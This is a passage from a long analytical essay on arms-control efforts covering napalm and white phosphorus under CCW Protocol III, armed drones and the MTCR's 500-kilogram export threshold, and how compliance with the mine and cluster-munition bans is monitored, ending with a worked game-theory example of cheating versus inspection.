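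But attention doesn't fully explain the timing. NATO countries had used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999, and American forces had used them in Afghanistan and Iraq. Each time there were protests and reports but no treaty. Norway's involvement also began before the war in Lebanon. Borrie traces it to October 2005, when the parties forming a new coalition government included international action on cluster munitions in their agreement. So the war cannot be why Norway decided to act, though it may well be why so many other governments came when Norway invited them.

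## Regulating by design purpose: incendiary weapons

States agreed on a protocol for incendiary weapons long before they agreed on any rule for cluster munitions, but the protocol is weak. It restricts where armies may use incendiary weapons, lets them keep all the ones they own, and does not limit burning enemy soldiers in open country. This is odd, because napalm already had one of the worst reputations of any conventional weapon when states agreed on the protocol.

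### How napalm became notorious

Napalm is petrol thickened into a gel, so it sticks to whatever it lands on and keeps burning. American chemists developed it during the Second World War, and American bombers used it in the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945. Human Rights Watch (2025) cites witnesses who saw family members catch fire. The burns often go through the skin into nerves and muscle, and survivors may need lifelong treatment.

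The public did not object to napalm at first. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, examined coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1945 to 1980. For about a year of the Korean War, daily military communiqués listed napalm among the weapons in use, and neither paper reported any protest. After an article described in detail what napalm had done to one person, churches, civic groups and letter writers began to condemn the weapon.

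That outcry ended with the war, but people remembered napalm when it appeared in Vietnam. The philosopher Bertrand Russell attacked its use there in a letter to the *New York Times* in 1963, and the paper disputed the accusation. By April 1965 demonstrators were naming the weapon in their protests, and some activists later used it to burn military draft files. In 1972 newspapers printed the photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack at Trang Bang.

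### Two weapons in the same talks

When governments began discussing inhumane weapons in 1974, Sweden led a group of seven states that wanted to ban both napalm and cluster munitions. The cluster munitions proposal met resistance, and by 1976 the group had largely stopped pressing it. Delegates turned to subjects where agreement looked more likely, including napalm. At the preparatory meetings for the CCW, only Mexico still offered a text on cluster munitions, and no working group took it up.

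Rosert chose napalm and cluster munitions because they were otherwise so alike. Both caused terrible wounds over wide areas, American forces had used both on a huge scale in Vietnam, and the same governments discussed both at the same meetings. But napalm got about seven times as much attention in the two newspapers, which also mentioned 14 times as many protests and similar actions against it. In the UN General Assembly's debates, the gap was about twentyfold. Secretary-General U Thant devoted a report to napalm in 1972, but nobody at that level championed the cause against cluster munitions.

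According to Rosert, coverage of both weapons came before the protests, which suggests that the campaign against napalm did not create the attention napalm received. But the campaigners had another advantage that is hard to separate from attention: everybody can imagine being burned, whereas the diplomats' term for cluster munitions, "anti-personnel fragmentation weapons", suggests no particular injury.

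By the time of the final negotiations, the Vietnam War was over and the press had mostly lost interest. Delegates still felt they had to agree on a rule on napalm. One said an agreement without it would look like "a fire-brigade which had forgotten to bring the hose-pipe". The United States resisted until the last days, and the Soviet Union would agree only if the Americans did. According to Rosert, the Americans eventually agreed because of the memory of the protests and the persistence of Sweden's group.

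Her comparison explains why napalm got a protocol and cluster munitions did not, but not why the protocol stopped short of a ban. The only weapon the CCW banned outright in 1980 was one that wounds with fragments invisible to X-rays. The public had barely heard of it, and armies had no use for it. Armies did have a use for incendiary weapons, which is the more likely reason the protocol only restricted them.

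### The military case for fire

Governments had once nearly agreed to ban incendiary weapons altogether. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, Britain proposed banning the use, production and stockpiling of these weapons, including flamethrowers. Watts reports that every state represented seemed to support the idea, but the conference collapsed without adopting the ban.

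The world war that followed gave armies much more experience with fire. A flamethrower can reach into bunkers and caves, round corners and through narrow openings where bullets can't. Soldiers who would sit out a bombardment may run from fire. Pilots could drop napalm fairly close to their own infantry because it throws out few fragments. During the CCW talks, opponents of a ban called incendiaries a military necessity and presented studies that rated them above other weapons. Watts notes that blinding lasers, by contrast, didn't let armies reach any new targets.

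The compromise protected civilians but not soldiers. Watts therefore reads the protocol as an application of the principle of distinction rather than of the rule against unnecessary suffering. He adds that states spent years on incendiary weapons and wrote no limit on using them against combatants, which makes it harder to argue that such use always causes unnecessary suffering and is therefore already unlawful.

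### What Protocol III covers

Article 1 defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people through a chemical reaction in a substance delivered on the target. It excludes two groups of munitions. The first group is flares, tracers, smoke shells and signalling devices, whose incendiary effects are supposedly incidental. The second is munitions that combine fire with blast, penetration or fragments, such as armour-piercing shells, as long as their makers did not design the fire specifically to burn people.

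Article 2 repeats the general law's ban on attacking civilians and applies it to incendiary weapons. It also adds rules for military targets inside a "concentration of civilians", such as an inhabited town or a column of refugees. Aircraft may never attack such a target with incendiary weapons. Artillery and other ground forces may, if the target is "clearly separated" from the civilians and the attackers take all feasible precautions. A walled barracks surrounded by open land on the edge of a town might qualify. The article also protects forests, except where they hide soldiers or other military targets.

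Human Rights Watch (2024) suggests that the weaker rule for ground forces may reflect worries from the 1970s that no longer matter. People then remembered the fire raids in Tokyo and Vietnam, which had come from the air. Modern rocket launchers can also spread fire over a neighbourhood and cause the same burns.

The table applies the protocol to four weapons.

| Weapon | Is it an incendiary weapon under Article 1? | Use against troops in open country | Use against a military target in an inhabited town |
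|---|---|---|---|
| Napalm bomb dropped by an aircraft | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Thermite released by a drone | Yes | Allowed, even if the troops are hiding in a wood | Forbidden |
| Artillery rocket filled with thermite | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden, unless the target is clearly separated and the attackers take precautions |
| Artillery smoke shell filled with white phosphorus | No | The protocol does not apply | The protocol does not apply |

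Thermite is a mixture of metal powder and metal oxide that burns at more than 2,000 degrees Celsius. The 1980 definition of an incendiary weapon clearly covers a small drone that pours thermite over a trench, because the load has no purpose except to burn, though no negotiator at the time was thinking of such a weapon. The stricter rule applies because the thermite is delivered by air.

White phosphorus is harder to classify by design purpose because it both ignites on contact with oxygen and gives off thick white smoke. A common American shell bursts in the air and scatters 116 felt wedges soaked in white phosphorus over an area up to 250 metres across. According to the International Human Rights Clinic's *UN General Assembly Should Respond to Global Concerns*, white phosphorus can burn people to the bone. Surgeons have to remove every fragment because any left behind can reignite when exposed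 to air.

Article 1 defines incendiary weapons by their primary purpose and names smoke systems as an example of what it excludes. The shell is therefore probably excluded as long as armies buy it to make smoke, even though one could argue that its fire isn't incidental because burning produces the smoke.

### What users have said

American forces fired white phosphorus in the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004. The State Department at first said they had used it to light up enemy positions at night. Then reporters noticed an article in *Field Artillery*, a US Army magazine, in which three soldiers from the battle described "shake and bake" missions. They had fired phosphorus to drive insurgents out of trenches and holes, then high explosive to kill them. In November 2005 a Pentagon spokesman admitted that troops had used white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon against fighters, and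 said this was legal. The United States had not yet joined the protocol, which would not have covered the shells anyway.

Israel used phosphorus shells over Gaza in the war of 2008 and 2009, and some of them set fire to a UN relief compound. In its report on the war, the government said its forces had fired the shells to screen troops with smoke, and that smoke shells are not incendiary weapons under Protocol III. Israel has never joined the protocol, but it still used the protocol's definition as a defence. The army gave a similar answer in late 2023, saying it used such shells for smoke and not to start fires.

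By then Human Rights Watch was collecting evidence of airburst phosphorus over populated parts of Lebanon and Gaza, eventually including at least 17 Lebanese municipalities. *Uncontrolled Burn* (Docherty, 2026) adds 23 verified incidents in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. Human Rights Watch investigated a 3 March 2026 attack on the town of Yohmor and located seven images that showed shells bursting over a residential area and rescuers dealing with fires in at least two homes and a car (AFP, *HRW accuses Israel of 'unlawfully' using white phosphorus in new Lebanon attacks*, 2026).

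Ukrainian units have been much more open about thermite. In September 2024 they published videos of drones flying along tree lines and dropping burning thermite on Russian positions, which they presented as a way to destroy the troops' cover. Protocol III allows this if no civilians were nearby. Russian forces have also used thermite drones, and have fired thermite rockets at Ukrainian towns. The weaker rule for ground-launched weapons applies to these rockets, so their legality depends on how far the target was from civilians and what precautions the gunners took.

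Human Rights Watch thinks outrage and changes in the law explain why no air force has recently carried out fire raids on the old scale. They probably helped, but air forces have also acquired guided bombs, which destroy a factory without burning down the city around it. The rule also did not stop smaller raids. In 2016 Human Rights Watch documented incendiary bombs dropped on opposition-held areas of Aleppo and Idlib during the joint air campaign by Syria and Russia. Russia has accepted the protocol, but Syria is outside the CCW.

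### The American reservation

When the Clinton administration sent the protocol to the Senate in 1997, it explained why the United States wanted a reservation allowing some incendiary attacks among civilians. It said that destroying a biological weapons plant takes intense heat, and that ordinary explosives might scatter the germs over people living nearby. It also said that destroying a fuel depot could take up to eight times as many high-explosive bombs as incendiary ones.

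The example of the germs is a good one, because a ban that ignores consequences could lead to civilian deaths there. But the reservation isn't limited to such plants. It applies wherever American commanders expect fire to do less damage, and they make that judgment themselves before the attack. The reservation is also hard to reconcile with the defence of white phosphorus, because the United States wants napalm judged by its likely effects, while the exclusion of smoke shells depends on judging them only by type.

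### What goes wrong with "primarily designed"

Witnesses can film a shell bursting over houses, and doctors can describe the burns, but neither can show what the shell's designers mainly intended. The pictures from Yohmor are good evidence of what happened there, but they don't bring the shell under Protocol III. Human Rights Watch therefore argues that airburst phosphorus over a populated area breaks the general duty of distinction, because nobody can direct the burning pieces at soldiers alone. Docherty also relies on the Martens Clause, an old provision under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty covers a subject. Both arguments are reasonable, but they rest on general principles, which governments can easily dispute.

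The definition also settles a weapon's legal status before anyone fires it. When soldiers in Fallujah used smoke shells to force people out of cover, the shells were still legally classified as smoke shells. An army that wants the effect of an incendiary weapon in a town therefore has a reason to choose a munition classified as something else.

Later negotiators avoided this wording in the laser protocol and the Mine Ban Treaty. If Protocol III had also covered weapons with several combat functions, as the laser protocol does, the article in *Field Artillery* would have been useful evidence. A critic would still have had to show that the designers, and not only the gunners, intended this use.

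A rule based purely on effects would cover much of an army's stock, because tracers and ordinary bombs also start fires that can burn people. The negotiators needed some way to exclude these munitions. Docherty's demand is narrower. Interviewed for Anadolu's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law* (2026), she asked that white phosphorus munitions face the same restrictions as other incendiary weapons. Those restrictions mainly apply near civilians, so armies could still use phosphorus smoke in open country. They would lose it in most towns, where smoke hides soldiers crossing a street under fire. But smoke shells without phosphorus exist, and Human Rights Watch pointed out after the 2009 war that an Israeli company made one, so closing the gap would probably weaken armies only slightly.

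### Attempts to reopen the protocol

Amending the protocol requires consensus, and critics have not secured even formal talks about its flaws. In 2020 Human Rights Watch complained that governments were still "discussing whether to discuss" them. At the December 2021 review conference, twenty states asked for dedicated discussions. Ireland proposed informal consultations for the following year, which would not have committed any state to a new rule. Russia and Cuba blocked Ireland's proposal, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

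A year later, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), a group of civil society organisations urged governments to try again, and to meet outside the CCW if anyone blocked the talks. The annual meetings then got worse. In November 2023 Russia objected to the presence of observers, so delegates met informally and negotiated the final document behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* notes that the document contained nothing on incendiary weapons. Reaching Critical Will also reports that the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

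The review conference of November 2026 was the next real opportunity. Several countries asked for a year of dedicated discussions on incendiary weapons, and on white phosphorus in particular. Docherty told Anadolu that a small number of states, which she did not name, opposed the request and that it failed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused at the same conference to accept even the word "negotiate" in the decision on autonomous weapons.

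Human Rights Watch now recommends negotiating in a forum that doesn't require consensus. Opponents of landmines and cluster munitions did this, but in both cases a government offered to lead and set a deadline. No government has yet done so for incendiary weapons. A new treaty could drop the words "primarily designed" and treat white phosphorus like napalm. It probably wouldn't bind Israel, which hasn't joined even the weaker Protocol III, so at first it would have to work through stigma. Napalm shows that this is possible to some extent. When American marines dropped firebombs in Iraq in 2003, the Pentagon insisted that they were not napalm because the fuel was a slightly different mixture. Officials evidently thought this difference would matter to the public, although Protocol III treats both weapons the same.

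## Treating a weapon as a vehicle for other weapons: armed drones

Opponents of earlier weapons could object to specific injuries, such as burns, lost legs and blindness. An armed drone causes no distinctive injury, because the people it hits suffer the same wounds as they would in an attack by a piloted aircraft. Governments that use armed drones have therefore argued that the general law of war is enough.

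### A familiar aircraft with a familiar missile

Armies first used drones mainly for reconnaissance. *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), mentions American surveillance drones over Vietnam, Israeli drones that located targets for piloted aircraft in Lebanon in 1982, and unarmed American Predators over the Balkans in the 1990s. In 2001, the United States began killing people in Afghanistan with missiles fired from drones. By then armies were familiar with both drones and missiles, so a drone carrying a missile hardly looked like a new weapon.

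The usual defence of armed drones separates the vehicle, which military writers call a platform, from the weapons it carries. On this view, a drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board, its missiles are already lawful on other aircraft, and a person still aims them. *Mapping* (2018), a survey by the campaign group Article 36 of what governments had said about drones, records that France and Britain took this position in the UN Human Rights Council in 2014, holding that armed drones were the same as other means of warfare and that existing law was adequate. UNIDIR, which wants stricter standards, also accepts that armed drones are not inherently unlawful.

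Defenders add that drones may spare civilians. Larger models can circle over a target for up to 40 hours, so operators can wait until bystanders have left. They work in shifts from a safe base, and a large team can study the video before anyone fires. A fighter pilot has less fuel and time, and more reason to worry about being shot down.

This is a real advantage, but precision only means that the missile lands where the operator aims it. If the operator has mistaken a farmer for a fighter, the missile will hit the farmer. The result also depends on who runs the programme. Charli Carpenter, writing at Duck of Minerva, discusses a proposal by the civilian protection advocate Sarah Holewinski and the military analyst Larry Lewis to take American drones away from the CIA and leave them to the armed forces, whose personnel are trained in the law of war. Holewinski and Lewis expected this to reduce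 civilian deaths. If they were right, the same aircraft can be more or less dangerous to civilians under different operators, which supports the governments' view that the drone itself is not at fault. It also means that using a drone does not guarantee a humane strike.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the controversy concerned American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the CIA and the armed forces used drones for targeted killing, the deliberate killing of a particular person selected in advance. In a war, soldiers may do this to enemy fighters. Outside war, human rights law allows a government to kill only in very narrow circumstances, such as to stop an imminent threat to life. The United States argued that it was at war with al-Qaeda and its allies wherever they were. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch replied that many of these killings were probably illegal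 even when the missile hit the intended person.

Critics also complained about secrecy. Intelligence agencies disclose less than armies do, and many strikes took place in remote areas that investigators could hardly reach. UNIDIR adds that governments were tempted to stretch the law to fit what drones could do, for example by broadening who counted as a legitimate target.

Another objection was that drones make it too easy to use force, because a government that risks no pilots may attack when it would otherwise have held back. The Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty* notes that governments' use of drones outside traditional battlefields arguably shows this happening, but that nobody has fully examined the consequences. Doing so would be hard because we don't know how many of these strikes the United States would have carried out with piloted aircraft or commandos if it had no drones.

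Carpenter concluded from the first of these complaints that campaigners should concentrate on targeted killing rather than on the aircraft. She reasoned that the United States could continue targeted killing with piloted aircraft or artillery if states banned armed drones, but would have little use for armed drones outside regular wars if it stopped targeted killing. A ban on landmines is different because, without mines, there is usually nothing in a field that would explode when a farmer steps on it.

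She probably understates how much the aircraft matters. Sending pilots or commandos into Pakistan hundreds of times would have been far more expensive, and more lives would probably have been lost, so a ban would have prevented at least some killings. Article 36's *Approaches to Technology and Policy* (2018) attributes the problem to the combination of the technology's features and the erosion of legal limits. It also points out that drones harm communities by constantly flying over them, a harm that a fighter jet's brief pass does not cause.

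Even so, campaigners had no suitable existing principle on which to base a ban. The principles of unnecessary suffering and distinction concern what a weapon does to the people it hits, not how readily a president decides to fire it. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions had been based on the likelihood of indiscriminate force, and Article 36 itself accepted that this was not the problem with drones.

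The critics had trouble finding a forum too. In March 2014 Pakistan put a resolution on drones to the Human Rights Council, which adopted it by 27 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it. In the council's debates that year, Britain, France and Germany argued that drones belonged in a disarmament forum instead. But UNIDIR doubted that the CCW was a suitable one, because it deals with armed conflict and much of the concern was about strikes outside it. The resolution, the critics' main diplomatic success, only called on governments to obey existing law, be open about their strikes and investigate them. It therefore treated drones as lawful weapons that some governments were misusing.

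### Why no campaign for a ban formed

Armed drones had identifiable victims and plenty of press coverage, which autonomous weapons lacked when campaigners took them up. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, both large organisations, also published research on drones, so Carpenter's theory that issues stall when gatekeepers ignore them doesn't fit this case well.

In *Targeting Drones*, a doctoral dissertation that Carpenter supervised, Nylen (2021) looks for the reason among the activists. She examined 300 advocacy documents, interviewed 38 people involved, and found that the activists disagreed about what to ask for. One group wanted governments to use drones lawfully, while the other, which included pacifist and religious organisations, wanted to ban them. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns also had internal arguments, but they eventually agreed on a demand. The drone activists never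 did, despite working on the issue for more than a decade.

The killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani shows how this worked. An American drone strike killed him and nine other people in Baghdad in January 2020. It was the first time the United States had used a drone to kill an official of a government it was not at war with, and experts quickly questioned whether it was legal. A media specialist who coordinated several of the organisations tried to issue a joint statement at once. Some of them wanted to call the strike illegal, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty hesitated. Others suggested reissuing old statements, but the two didn't accept that either. More than a month later there was still no joint statement.

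Nylen also found that smaller groups influenced the outcome by choosing whom to work with, which she calls "inverse vetting". Pakistani activists, for instance, tended to distrust the international organisations and saw drones as one part of a larger problem. Theories of advocacy usually describe powerful organisations choosing among local causes, but here local groups could also refuse a powerful organisation's framing. Without their support, it was harder for that organisation to claim to speak for the victims.

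The disagreement among activists may have been a symptom of the weak legal case for a ban as much as a cause of the failure to get one. Human Rights Watch's mandate requires it to argue from human rights and humanitarian law, as Carpenter explained in another Duck of Minerva post. Neither body of law prohibited drones themselves. The organisation could easily denounce a particular strike, but it had little legal basis for demanding a ban on the aircraft, and better coordination among activists would not have provided that basis.

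Some of the people who might have run a campaign against drones were also moving on to autonomous weapons. Activists had often discussed the two together. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report separated them by focusing on weapons that attack without a human decision. This made the new campaign's demand clearer, but it probably also helped remotely piloted drones look acceptable by comparison, since a person still decides when to fire. The website that published Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) still includes armed drones among the field's issues, but none of the seven campaigns it lists is about drones.

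### The 500-kilogram limit

The main numerical limit on exports of large drones comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its members, now 35, voluntarily apply common guidelines when companies ask for permission to export. The MTCR is not a treaty, and its guidelines do not restrict what a country may build or use itself.

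The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the regime's Category I, the most sensitive, includes any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports and approve them only rarely. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry, and leaves members more freedom to approve a sale. The limits apply whether or not the drone is armed. Five hundred kilograms is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, so the main rule is about whether a drone could deliver one.

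The MQ-9 Reaper, the large American drone that carried out many of the strikes described above, can carry well over a tonne and fly well over a thousand kilometres, which puts it in Category I. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that its operator steers through video goggles, usually into the target, where it explodes. It typically carries a few kilograms for at most a few tens of kilometres, far below both Category I limits. A piloted F-16 can carry several tonnes of bombs, but the regime doesn't cover it because the founders left out manned aircraft. The limits therefore don't reflect how dangerous an aircraft is to people on the ground.

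Large modern drones came under the rule almost by accident. According to Common Dreams (2020), no modern type of drone met the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre thresholds when governments set them. Manufacturers later built some that did. In the late 2000s the members considered exempting these drones but decided against it.

### From missile to fighter jet

The United States wanted to change the rule because it was losing sales. China is not a member, although it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and according to press and expert reports it exports Category I drones. From 2017, American officials submitted a series of proposals to relax the rule, including one in March 2018 to move some slower drones into Category II, but the other members did not agree.

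In July 2020 the first Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat a selected group of Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour. The propeller-driven MQ-9 is much slower than that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* notes that American arms manufacturers had lobbied for years to make large drones easier to export. The Biden administration kept the policy.

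The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone export requests case by case, much as it does for manned fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

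For export purposes, the United States had treated the MQ-9 first as a sensitive missile, then as a less sensitive one, and finally as something like a fighter jet, although neither the aircraft nor the regime's guidelines had changed in any relevant way. The last step brought American export policy into line with the argument that a drone is just an aircraft without a pilot. It also showed that a voluntary limit is weak when a member can change what it applies to without asking the others.

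The change has some merit, because a reusable drone that flies home after a mission resembles an aircraft more than a missile. Two RAND reports also played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that exceptions for drones could make it easier to justify exceptions for missiles with conventional warheads. Later events suggest he had a point. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the 2025 decision as too modest and describes selective exports of American missiles, as well as drones, as "part of the solution".

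### The 2016 declaration

The United States had earlier tried to get other governments to agree on standards. In February 2015 the Obama administration adopted a policy for U.S. exports of military drones, and on 5 October 2016 it published a joint declaration with more than 40 other countries on the export and later use of armed drones. By July 2018, 53 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, Germany and Ukraine. Jensen, in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, points out that China, Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates were missing. Russia and India were also missing.

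The declaration is a political commitment to five general principles and is not legally binding. The State Department presented it as a sign of growing agreement that international law applies to drones. France and Britain had said much the same in Geneva when they argued that no new rules were needed.

Article 36 found the principles vague and weaker than the Arms Trade Treaty. The declaration covered exports and how buyers later used the drones, but not how countries were already using their own, so it left out the American strikes that had caused most of the concern. Supporters of drone exports also disliked the declaration. A writer at Lawfare expected it to do little to slow the spread of armed drones and thought it might hurt American sales.

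The endorsing governments planned to start working out detailed standards in spring 2017. That March, Defense News' *Uncertainty at State Department Holding Up New Agreement on Armed Drones* (2017) reported that the change of administration in Washington had delayed the talks. A small group led by the United States, reportedly including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, later began drafting the standards. The Dutch peace organisation PAX urged governments to make them legally binding. In July 2018 the group still had not released a text, and it was unclear whether it ever would. By then the American government was trying to loosen the missile regime's limits on drones, so it had little reason to write stricter standards elsewhere.

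### Drones by the million

In 2017 UNIDIR estimated that up to 28 governments had armed drones. Dorsey and Amaral (2021) could confirm only four in Europe: Britain, France, Serbia and Ukraine. Most of these drones were large, expensive aircraft that returned to base. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have come to use small drones all along the front, and the two countries build millions of them each year.

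The platform argument doesn't fit FPV drones well. UNIDIR defined an armed drone as a recoverable aircraft, distinct from the weapons it carries, and excluded single-use drones. An FPV drone that explodes on a soldier is both the aircraft and the weapon. A treaty could therefore treat it as a munition, as the Convention on Cluster Munitions treats a bomblet. But the operator can usually see the target, and the explosion causes ordinary blast and fragment wounds, so opponents would still lack a distinctive injury to condemn.

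A ban on possession would be even harder to write, because many FPV drones use the same motors, cameras and batteries as hobby aircraft, and soldiers can add the explosive shortly before a flight. In August 2026 the US Commerce Department eased controls on many commercial drones, partly because, as Baker McKenzie reports, buyers around the world can now easily get capabilities that officials once considered sensitive.

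China, the largest producer, has tightened some of its export controls and loosened others. From 18 November 2026, exporters need a licence for certain drones, engines and related technology, and for autopilots specially designed for unmanned aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, adds that some products now common in civilian use will become easier to export. FPV drones usually fly for well under an hour, so a threshold based on long endurance would miss most of them, though controls on parts may not. Such rules can slow deliveries to an army, but adopting them doesn't imply that a government considers the weapon unacceptable.

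The politics have also changed since around 2010, when the best-known user of armed drones was a superpower attacking people in poor countries. Ukraine now relies on armed drones to defend itself against a larger army. Livingstone (2026), in *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs*, reports that after years of struggling to arm its million active-duty soldiers, the government in Kyiv has been wary of letting Ukrainian manufacturers export weapons. To ban armed drones, the European governments that led earlier bans would have to ask Ukraine to give up one of its most useful weapons, at a time when some of their neighbours are leaving the landmine treaty because of Russia. A general ban is no longer realistic, but rules on particular uses, such as killing people outside armed conflict, would still be possible because they don't require anyone to give up the aircraft.

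### Whether a restriction was possible around 2010

A ban on armed drones might have been achievable around 2010, because few countries had anything to lose. Only the United States, Israel and Britain were then known to have used them in combat. A treaty could have forbidden mounting weapons on reusable unmanned aircraft while still allowing surveillance drones. One reader of Carpenter's post argued that armies would lose little, because a drone could watch the target and a piloted aircraft could fire the missile. As with blinding lasers, the United States also had a selfish reason for restraint, because rivals would eventually get the weapon too. The vote of 2014 suggests that many governments would at least have considered a ban.

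Blinding lasers were prototypes that the Pentagon could cancel, whereas armed drones were already one of America's main weapons against al-Qaeda. Opponents of landmines and cluster munitions could quote officers who thought those weapons worked badly, but nobody could say that of the Reaper. Drones were attractive because they kept pilots out of danger, and using piloted aircraft instead would have brought that risk back. A ban on arming drones would also have been easy to evade, because an army can fit missiles to a surveillance drone, as the United States had done with the Predator.

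The governments that complained about drones did not necessarily want to go without them. Pakistan called for specific rules in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and in 2015 it used armed drones in combat itself. Iraq and Nigeria first did so the same year. These governments objected to how the United States used its drones, and would probably have resisted a treaty that stopped them from acquiring their own.

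A ban was therefore probably unachievable even in 2010. Countries could in principle have made a treaty without the United States, as they did with landmines, but they would have needed a government willing to lead and activists who agreed on what to demand, and neither existed for drones. A rule requiring governments to acknowledge and investigate each targeted killing was more likely to succeed, since several of America's allies also wanted more openness. That rule would have applied equally to missiles fired from piloted jets, and would have left the drone a conventional weapon.

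## How compliance is checked, and whether the bans have held

Under some nuclear treaties, inspectors count missiles and visit factories. The bans on blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions don't provide for routine inspections, so to judge whether others are complying, governments depend on what other members report about themselves and on what campaigners find out.

### What each treaty requires

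| | Laser protocol | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| National reports | None | Every year | Every year |
| Destroying stockpiles | No duty | Within four years | Within eight years, with extensions if needed |
| Clearing land | No duty | Within ten years, with extensions if needed | Within ten years, with extensions if needed |
| Suspected breach | No procedure | Questions through the UN; members can vote to send experts | Questions through the UN; members can suggest next steps or create a procedure |
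| Campaigners' annual monitor | None | Since 1999 | Since 2010 |

Like the protocol on blinding lasers, the protocol on incendiary weapons has no provisions for checking compliance. In 2006 the CCW's members agreed to report on how they carry out all of its protocols, but a report that a state has no blinding lasers contains nothing other governments can check.

Reports on mines and cluster munitions are more useful because they list types and quantities, which other governments can compare with past purchases and with weapons later found on a battlefield. But Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest findings on cluster munitions, notes that only about half the members regularly send the annual update. Five, including Rwanda and Guinea, have never sent a first report. Some of these governments may just be short of staff,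 but outsiders cannot tell whether they are neglecting the reports or hiding something.

The Mine Ban Treaty also allows investigations. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can question it through the UN Secretary-General. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the members can meet and vote to send up to nine experts, who may spend 14 days in the country. The host may keep them away from sensitive equipment and areas. As far as is publicly known, members have never sent such a mission. They have preferred to talk to the government concerned, as they did with Yemen, which admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines two years earlier.

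The border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, would be an obvious place to use this power. Thailand accuses Cambodia of laying new mines there, which Cambodia denies. Campaigners found evidence of new use but could not confirm who was responsible, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). A similar question arose in Mali, a member of the cluster munitions treaty, after cluster munitions were used there in May 2026.

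### Monitoring by campaigners

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes *Landmine Monitor*, and its partner, the Cluster Munition Coalition, publishes *Cluster Munition Monitor*. Their researchers collect casualty records, photographs of weapon remnants, export notices and official statements. Both reports usually come out shortly before the treaties' members meet, when governments can expect questions.

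The monitors also cover states that never joined. In 2026 the coalition added Ukraine to its list of cluster munition producers after re-examining evidence that the country had tested a missile with a cluster warhead in 2019. The coalition also found that Israel had resumed production under a contract with the US Department of Defense (Mines Action Canada, 2026). Israel had said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped.

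Campaigners who want the bans to succeed write these reports, so they have a reason to present the treaties favourably. But they have also reported mine use by Ukraine, even though many of the mine ban treaty's strongest supporters back Ukraine in the war. They cannot enter depots or factories, which is a greater weakness than any bias. Recent funding cuts have also made monitoring harder, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

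### Why governments refuse inspections

A government that intends to comply with a ban may still have good reason to refuse more intrusive checks. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. An inspector who visits a base to look for a forbidden weapon also learns where the guards stand and how the lawful weapons are stored.

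They show this with a model of two states. State B can arm secretly, and state A can respond with war or an arms race. In the simplest kind of deal, B promises not to arm and A watches from outside. Such a deal is possible only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 100 points, and that without a deal they fight, which leaves A with 60 points and B with 30. The other symbols could then have these values:

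- S, the amount a deal saves by avoiding the fight, is 10.
- G, B's gain if it arms successfully, is 40.
- λ, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 20%.
- k, the cost of an attempt, is 1.8.
- τ, the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, is 25% if A relies on satellites and spies.
- δ, the weight of the next period compared with the present one, is 0.9.

By cheating, B can expect to gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 − 1.8, or 5.4 points, and to lose 0.9 × 0.4 × 10, or 3.6 points, because A finds out about the attempt 40% of the time, either when it succeeds or before. B does better by cheating, so no deal of this kind is possible. If inspectors raise τ above the break-even point of 50%, B does better by keeping its promise. At 75%, for example, the expected loss is 7.2 points.

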